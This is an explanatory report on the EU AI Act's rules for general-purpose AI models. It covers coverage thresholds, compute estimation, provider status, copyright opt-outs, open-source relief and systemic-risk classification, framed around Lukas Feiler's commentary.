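# Lukas Feiler's commentary on the EU rules for general-purpose AI models and systemic risk

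## The commentary, and how to decide whether a model is covered

Lukas Feiler is a technology lawyer in Vienna and co-author of an article-by-article commentary on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants, and sets rules according to their use. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) deals with general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different jobs and which other companies build into their own products. A company that places such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. The company has further duties if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training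 used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

A company first has to work out whether its model falls under Chapter V, and whether it or someone else is the "provider" responsible for the model.

### Feiler and the commentaries

Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, where he leads the Vienna office's AI desk. His profile on the firm's site, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, lists earlier work as a software developer and system administrator in New York, Vienna and Leeds, and teaching posts in data protection and AI law at the University of Vienna and Sigmund Freud University Vienna. He regularly acts for large technology companies. He represented Google before the EU's Court of Justice in Case C-376/22, which established that the member state where an online provider is based has exclusive authority to regulate it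 under the E-Commerce Directive. He has also appeared in more than 25 cases against the data protection activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. His practice is relevant background where the commentary takes sides on a disputed duty, but readers can't infer from it what the book concludes on any particular article.

A legal commentary prints each article of a statute and explains what it means, how it fits with the articles around it and where the wording is unclear. Lawyers in German-speaking countries rely heavily on commentaries, and courts there cite them. Commentaries are not legally binding, but they are most useful when a law is new and courts have hardly interpreted it, as is the case with the AI Act.

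Feiler's commentary first appeared in German in 2024, written with Nikolaus Forgó. The English edition, *The EU AI Act* by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), came out in October 2025 at about 500 pages and a list price of £195. The University of Vienna's record of the book says its intended readers include businesses looking for initial guidance, as well as lawyers and judges. The commentary on Chapter V takes up pages 281 to 302. Article 53, on the duties of all providers, gets the most space at six pages, while Article 55, on systemic-risk duties, gets three. The definitions in Article 3 begin on page 85 and run for forty pages. A reader deciding whether a model is covered would start there, because the test is in Article 3, not Chapter V.

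Feiler also discusses those definitions in a second book, a large multi-author commentary edited by Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Nikolaus Forgó and Peggy Valcke. He and Beat König wrote its chapter on Article 3. Another chapter, *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* (2024), has a publication date of 22 November 2024.

All three books are commercial publications, and only their tables of contents and publishers' descriptions are public. The readings of Chapter V below therefore come from the Act, the Commission and other lawyers, and do not represent the views of Feiler or his co-authors.

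Two documents published in July 2025 changed how lawyers approach Chapter V. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July to show compliance, and the Commission's guidelines of 18 July explain who has to comply. The German edition and the Feiler and König chapter predate both documents. The English edition came out about three months after them, but its table of contents follows the Act's article numbers and doesn't show how far the book takes them into account.

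### Model or system

Chapter V applies to AI models, but the Act never defines "AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* does define an AI system, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot is therefore a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. A company that builds both has two sets of duties, because the recital treats the model as being on the market once the company's own system is.

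### Significant generality and the range of tasks

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. How the developer releases the model makes no difference. The article sets no numerical threshold for these criteria. The closest is in Recital 98, under which a model should count as general and versatile enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, that is, by predicting parts of raw data without human labels.

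The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn the recital into an indicative test that companies can apply. Under this test, a model counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It ranked language first among the modalities because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

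The recital and the guidelines do not cover the same models. In an annex, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's size mark, but falls below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Another has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A language model with exactly one billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a high bar for "a large amount of data".

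The criterion is also not conclusive. In exceptional cases, a model that meets it is outside Chapter V because it lacks generality or cannot perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that does not meet it is covered because it has both qualities. Most of the European Commission's examples are narrow models trained with plenty of compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it does only transcription well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. A chess engine or a weather model with the same compute does not meet the criterion, because it does not generate the required type of output.

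The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) opened the drafting in April 2025. Between that working paper and the final text, the threshold rose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and a rebuttable presumption became an "indicative criterion", according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that it raised the figure because its earlier reference models below 10^23 FLOP were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. When the final guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

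### Estimating training compute

For many language models the estimate takes one line. The European Commission gives the standard approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how such networks learn. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more.

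Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about seven times the threshold, so if the model generates text and is not confined to a narrow task, it is very likely a general-purpose AI model. The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the provider believes the result is accurate within 30 per cent, and it asks providers to write down their assumptions. With that margin of error, the true figure here could be between about 5.0 and 9.4 × 10^23, which is still above the threshold.

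The formula suits dense transformers, the common design in which every parameter is used to process every token. It would overstate the compute of a model such as Llama 4, which comes in versions of 109 and 402 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, as Beurskens (2025) notes in lecture slides at the University of Passau. For other designs, or where the token count is unknown, a provider can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the Commission's annex took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50 per cent utilisation, or roughly 10^23 FLOP.

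The computation a provider must count depends on the purpose of the estimate. For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For models that may carry systemic risk, it uses a wider, cumulative count that also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. A developer that uses a large model to generate training text for a small one can therefore leave out the computation used to generate that text when it checks the small model against the 10^23 threshold.

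### Disputes over the threshold

The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, goes further. It objects that a single number breaks with the technological neutrality on which lawmakers originally built the Act, and doubts that training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary measure of a model's risk. The point about risk applies mainly to the 10^25 presumption, since the lower threshold is meant to capture generality, but compute is an imperfect measure of generality too. The transcription model shows that compute is not sufficient for generality, and a small model trained on a larger one's output may be versatile with relatively little compute of its own. The exceptions in the guidelines cover both cases, but to apply them a company has to return to the vague wording of Article 3(63). The Commission did not clarify that wording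 with a precise list of the capabilities and tasks that count, because it considered such a list unfeasible given how varied models and their uses are.

In slides from May 2025, before the guidelines were published that July, Beurskens read the Act's definition more broadly, as covering small models, refinements of existing models, and even purely algorithmic models that nobody has trained. The argument for including untrained models is that Article 3(63) refers to AI models "including" those trained on large amounts of data, which implies that there are others. This reading is hard to fault. Under the guidelines, however, an untrained model has no training compute, so it could be covered only through the exception for unusually capable models below the compute threshold. The difference matters because the guidelines do not bind providers or courts. They set out how the Commission will enforce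 the Act, but only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### Research, release and the provider

Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The exclusion ends when a model is released, whatever it was first built for. Under a separate provision, Article 2(6), the Act does not apply at all to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

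Placing a model on the market means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge. A company can supply a model through a download, a programming interface (API), a cloud service or a mobile app that contains it. The European Commission also counts a company's internal use of its own model if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The basis is recital 97, which exempts only purely internal processes that meet neither condition. A bank that trained its own model and used it to handle loan applications could therefore be covered even if it never supplied the model to anyone else, whereas a model that only sorts the bank's internal memos would probably be exempt.

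The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it is therefore the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the European Commission says this depends on the case. The same definition applies to providers based outside the EU.

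It is harder to identify the provider when the supply chain begins outside the EU. If a developer supplies its model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to have reached the EU market with the system and treats the original developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. The customer then becomes the provider and would have to answer for a model it did not train and may know little about. A company that builds on a foreign model therefore has good reason to check the licence for such an exclusion before selling in Europe.

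### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune existing models, training them further on their own data, rather than train new ones from scratch. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company doing it becomes a provider. The European Commission borrows from its general guide to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes. On this approach, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

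For the 8-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is a third of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, a fine-tuner would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed it. A substantial fine-tuning run on one billion tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking.

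If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. In the worked example, this would cut the permitted amount to roughly a seventh, or about 700 billion tokens, so a fine-tuner benefits from having the developer's figures.

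| Quantity for the example model | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model | 1 × 10^23 |
| Training compute (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuner becomes a provider above | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Same, if the original compute is unknown and cannot be estimated | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated identical modifications differently depending on the model's size. But the rule measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect, and a short round of training that uses little compute can change what a model can or will do. The guidelines allow for this in principle, since the actual test is whether the change is significant and the fraction is only an indication of that. The European Commission's *General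 FAQ* is firmer, and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. A company with a small but consequential modification could rely on the FAQ, but it is no more binding than the guidelines.

Under recital 109, a modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, so it documents its own changes and new training data. If a customer fine-tunes a model through an API and the original developer keeps control of the weights (the model's learned parameters), the European Commission treats that control as a possible reason to regard the developer rather than the customer as the one who modified the model.

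### When the duties apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its provider does to it after the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities. On that view, a 2026 update to a model from 2024 also has the 2027 deadline, unless the update rests on a new pre-training run.

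These duties were law for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement power took effect on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to model providers to 24 August. The 10^23 and one-third figures had not been replaced by then. In *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the law firm DLA Piper lists Commission guidance up to July 2026, and the July 2025 text is the only set of guidelines on general-purpose models in that list.

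## Documentation, copyright policy and the open-source relief

Article 53(1) gives providers of general-purpose AI models four duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. An open-source provider is exempt from the documentation duties only if it meets strict conditions.

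### Technical documentation for regulators

The provider must keep an up-to-date file on how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the AI Office and national authorities receive the file only on request, so the provider does not submit it at launch but needs to have it ready.

Annex XI to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the minimum content of the documentation. The provider must give a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can go into, its architecture and number of parameters, its input and output formats, its licence and its acceptable use policy. The provider must also explain how it made the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the provider selected it,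 the computation used in training, and the energy consumed, which the provider may estimate. Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to prescribe how providers measure compute and energy, so that their figures are comparable.

Companies that sign the code of practice record all this in a standard form, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. They keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

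### Information for downstream providers

A downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, needs to know what the model can and cannot do. The model's provider must give this information to any company that intends to integrate the model, not only to existing customers. The list in Annex XII is shorter than the list for regulators. It covers the technical means of integration, the maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data, but not compute, energy use or the reasons for design choices.

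Annex XII sets only the minimum. The information must also enable downstream providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act, so a provider that supplies every item in the annex may still have disclosed too little. However, the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets. Signatories to the code agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

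A company that builds a CV-screening tool on a language model could find this insufficient. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so the company will have to answer for the accuracy and data quality of a system whose main component it did not train. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that Annex XII leaves such companies with significant information gaps. According to the paper, the code does not close these gaps because it largely follows the annexes, and trade-secret restrictions can narrow disclosure further. The Act's remedy is Article 25(4), under which the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. A small software firm may struggle to get much from a large model developer in that negotiation.

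### Text and data mining, and the opt-out

To train a model, a developer first downloads and stores large numbers of texts, images or recordings. Under EU law, copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The EU's copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

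Article 4 of the directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, to copy it for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving the right. For content on the public internet, rightsholders should opt out in a machine-readable form. If they do, the developer needs a licence. A separate exception in Article 3, for scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions, has no opt-out.

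Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* says lawyers widely regard Article 4 as covering AI training, and recital 105 of the AI Act also connects the development of general-purpose models with text and data mining. Some rightsholders disagree. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reported that the signatories of a letter to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee argued that lawmakers never designed the exceptions for copying on this scale. The Court of Justice (CJEU) has not yet ruled on AI training, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised it on 3 November 2026 that the exception generally covers training, according to the CJEU's press release on his non-binding opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

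### What a copyright policy must do

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for identifying and complying with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Website operators usually express opt-outs in robots.txt, a small file listing the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit. Crawlers read this file before collecting pages, so a provider that trains on a ready-made dataset has to rely on the check made by whoever compiled it or repeat the check.

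The developers of OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded family of European language models, train on existing web-crawl data, most of it from sources that follow robots.txt. For some older data, they checked the crawl files and removed every domain whose robots.txt had disallowed access. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) report this in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, a study based on eight interviews with European projects.

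The code of practice is more specific than the Act. Clifford Chance explain that signatories commit not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers, and to exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale. Their crawlers must follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols. Signatories also tell rightsholders which crawlers they use and set up a contact point for complaints.

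One of the code's measures concerns outputs, which Article 53 does not mention. Signatories take proportionate technical precautions against infringing output and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Infringing output is a risk because models can memorise parts of their training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics reproduced by an OpenAI model were infringing copies.

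It is still unclear which signals other than robots.txt count as a valid opt-out. Robots.txt works by web address, so a photographer cannot use it to protect a picture that appears on someone else's site. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar would accept even a reservation in a website's terms of use, provided that current crawlers can reliably interpret it. On this view, the duty to respect opt-outs would grow as the technology improves, since a crawler with a language model can interpret sentences that older software could not.

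Technology companies want more predictability. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on an industry association's blog, Wham (2026) opposes any Commission move to mandate opt-out mechanisms that do not work well, and favours international standards. The open-source developers whom Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed also want a standard, because checking many different kinds of opt-out takes money and computing time they can hardly spare.

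### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so US law determines whether a developer may copy a book in California. Many developers train their models outside the EU, so it matters whether they must respect European opt-outs there too.

Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. The law firm Freshfields links the recital to lawmakers' apparent wish to prevent a "race to the bottom". A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons takes the recital's wording as a clear sign that Article 53(1)(c) has effect outside the EU.

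The main objection is that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article does not contain. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention training abroad. It requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and that law does not govern copying in California. An opt-out under the directive only removes an exception to the EU's reproduction right, so where that right does not apply, there is arguably nothing to opt out of. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* that the attempt to achieve extraterritorial effect through the recital is particularly controversial.

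One possible reply draws on Nordemann and Rasouli (2025), who classify the copyright provisions of Article 53 as public law in *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*. If that is right, respecting opt-outs is a condition of selling a model in the EU, much like a rule on how imported goods must be made. The Commission could fine a provider that ignored opt-outs when copying works in California, but the provider would not be liable for copyright infringement for that reason alone.

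This reply addresses territoriality better than the wording of the article, which still refers back to EU copyright law. Pinsent Masons point out that the code does not settle the matter either. Until a court does, the cautious course is to apply opt-outs to all crawling worldwide, though this means losing some training data.

### The public summary

The provider must publish the summary of training content on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than when the model reaches the EU market. The provider may have to update the summary after further training. On 24 July 2025, the AI Office issued a mandatory template for the summary, covering every stage of training but generally not material that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

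Clifford Chance describes a template in three parts. First, the provider gives general information about itself, the model, and the types and approximate amounts of data. Second, it lists its data sources, including the main datasets and the top 10 per cent of scraped web domains by amount of content, with an easier rule for small companies. Third, it describes how it identified opt-outs and removed illegal content. As a compromise to protect trade secrets, providers disclose less about licensed and private data than about public datasets.

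A newspaper could use such a summary to find out whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but not whether a particular article was in the data. A small blog will rarely be in the top tenth. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that transparency rules generally have the same weakness, in that they require less disclosure than rightsholders would need to enforce their rights. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work used. Szpunar is more optimistic about the existing summary and, according to Cornelißen, refers to it in answering how rightsholders can check whether developers respected their opt-outs.

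### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from the documentation duties towards both regulators and downstream providers. They must still cooperate with the authorities. They also still need a copyright policy and a public summary because, according to Recital 104, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or the provider's compliance with copyright law. Open-source providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint an EU representative. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

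To qualify, the provider must use a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and usage. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usage information should cover matters such as capabilities, limitations and means of integration, so an open-source provider still publishes some of what Annex XII would have required. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify even if outsiders cannot rebuild it.

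A provider that charges for the model loses the relief. Recital 103 extends this to other ways of making money from a model, such as collecting users' personal data for most purposes. Uploading the model to an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. Under the guidelines, paid support counts as monetisation only if users have to buy it to get the model.

According to the guidelines, a licence also does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, excludes companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for commercial uses. The provider may require credit and the same terms for later versions, and the guidelines allow some proportionate safety restrictions.

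GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, would fail these tests. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that its developers release their code and data openly but offer the model itself under either a free research licence or a paid commercial one. The developers plan to fund further development from the commercial licences.

The requirement to allow commercial use can also make copyright compliance harder, because a public research project that chooses an open licence may then have to respect opt-outs. The Polish project PLLUM consists entirely of research institutions and could have relied on the research exception in Article 3, which has no opt-out. It chose Article 4 instead because businesses were also meant to use the model. The German project SOOFI switched from Article 3 to Article 4 for a similar reason.

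### One model under two licences

Training the 8-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example took roughly a fourteenth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Suppose its developer releases it free of charge under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, and publishes the weights, a description of the architecture and a user guide. The developer then needs only the copyright policy and the public summary.

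If the developer instead releases the same files under a licence that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get special permission, the licence does not qualify under the guidelines. The developer then loses the relief entirely, even though very few companies are that large and everyone else has the same freedom as before.

| Duty | Who receives it, and when | Apache 2.0 | Licence with a user limit |
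|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No | Yes |
| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build on the model | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | The provider adopts it and applies it when gathering data | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | The public, by the time of release in the EU | Yes | Yes |

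### Loopholes and the code's omissions

In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, available from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, Veale and Quintais (2026) argue that the boundaries of these duties let companies avoid regulation through open-source models, non-commercial models and fine-tuning along the supply chain.

If the CV-screening company builds on the Apache-licensed model, the open-source relief leaves it with no right to the information in Annex XII, although its own duties are not reduced. It could still invoke Article 25(4), because the exemption there for open-source components does not extend to general-purpose AI models. But in practice, a developer that gives its model away has little reason to negotiate.

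Veale and Quintais also find "significant omissions and misstatements" in the code of practice, some of which could put a company that follows the code faithfully at risk of breaching the Act. The publishers' association STM (2025) recorded that the EU authorities had confirmed the code's adequacy by August 2025, but they did so before the paper appeared and so were not responding to its criticisms.

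The argument for the open-source relief is that openly released models are already transparent. This is a fair point about a model's behaviour, which anyone with the weights can test. It is much weaker for the origin of the training data, because a downstream company may have only the public summary to rely on.

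## Deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, and what follows

Every provider of a model with systemic risk, open-source or not, has four further duties under Article 55. Systemic risk here means a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

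### Two routes to classification

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

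Beurskens lists the Annex XIII criteria for designation as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, input and output modalities, benchmark results, impact on the internal market (from 10,000 business users) and the number of registered end users. The Commission weighs these together because recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for an overall assessment. In an FAQ on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with modest compute that is good at using other software on its own.

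A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it may still have them. Yet in the European Commission's view, a provider has to notify only when a model crosses the threshold or when a sufficiently large modification is made to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On that view, a provider with an unusually efficient frontier model below the threshold would have the Article 55 duties without having to notify anyone.

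### What counts towards 10^25

The total is cumulative. Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
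- evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
- the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one, that is, trains it to imitate the parent.

Take a language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual approximation, its training compute is

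6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold, even if the true figure is 30 per cent higher. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and generating synthetic data could use that up. If the larger model wrote some of the smaller model's training text, each generated token would take 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP, at two operations per parameter. About 4.6 trillion tokens would bring the smaller model to the threshold. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, 460 billion tokens of usable text would remain. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP spent on training the larger model would not count toward the smaller model's total.

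Not all lawyers read the distillation rule this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that a distilled variant inherits the compute of the original model. That is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions. The correct reading may depend on who does the distilling. In the Commission's view, a provider's later work on its own model does not create a new one, so a company's distilled version of its own model probably shares the original's classification, while a competitor's distilled version would not.

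### Notifying the Commission

Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. It would report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the number. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to keep monitoring the model's compute, including after release.

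If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and may fine the provider. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What a provider may rebut

A provider can submit arguments against classification with its notification, but the provisions do not fit together well. Article 51(2) presumes only that a model has high-impact capabilities, while Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that it presents systemic risk. Article 52(2) then allows the provider to show that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

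EY (2025) reads this procedure narrowly, as one in which the provider accepts that the model has high capabilities and disputes only the risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* also describes it as a way to show that a model presents no systemic risks. The wording of Article 52 supports this reading, because the "requirement" it refers to appears to be having high-impact capabilities rather than exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

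The European Commission allows both arguments. It reasons that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks. This reading is less faithful to the wording but makes more sense of the procedure, because on the narrow reading Article 52 would give a provider no way to rebut the presumption in Article 51(2).

Feiler, Forgó and Nebel discuss this procedure from page 285 of their commentary, according to the table of contents from Globe Law and Business. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) describes a forthcoming work as the first scholarly commentary devoted solely to the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

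The choice of reading greatly affects what a developer must prove. If the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model could dispute only the risk, it would have to show that a model as capable as the best in the world poses no systemic risk. It could not point to its safeguards, because the European Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. A small customer base would not be enough either, since the definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm unrelated to the model's reach.

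Disputing that the model has high-impact capabilities is more promising. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed standard. As developers train larger models, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leaders, and its provider has a better case. The provider bears the burden of proof and must offer arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The provider should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

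### The decision and later reassessment

A provider's duties continue while the European Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end from the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

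Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider whose model entered the category through the compute presumption has no equivalent express right, even if the model is far behind the most advanced models two years later.

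### Is compute the right measure?

The main practical argument for a compute threshold is that, before training starts, a developer already knows roughly how much computation it will use, whereas it can run benchmarks only once the model exists. The threshold also lets the Commission identify frontier developers without first testing every model. Because developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, some errors in both directions can be corrected.

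CERRE's objection to compute as a measure of risk is strongest where developers get more out of the same amount of computation, as with distillation. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Beurskens gives two figures alongside the threshold, about $20.8 million for 2023 and $10.4 million for 2024, which appear to be the cost of 10^25 FLOP in those years.

Some risks depend little on capability. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an article in a policy journal, identifies the concentration of power among a few developers and ideological homogenisation as systemic risks. These risks follow from how many people use a model, which can be considered under Annex XIII but not under the presumption.

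The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements.

### Evaluation and adversarial testing

Article 55 lists the additional duties in four points, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The commentary discusses them from page 296. Most of the practical detail is in the code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

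The provider must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. The Act does not name any protocols or specify who should do the testing or how long it should last.

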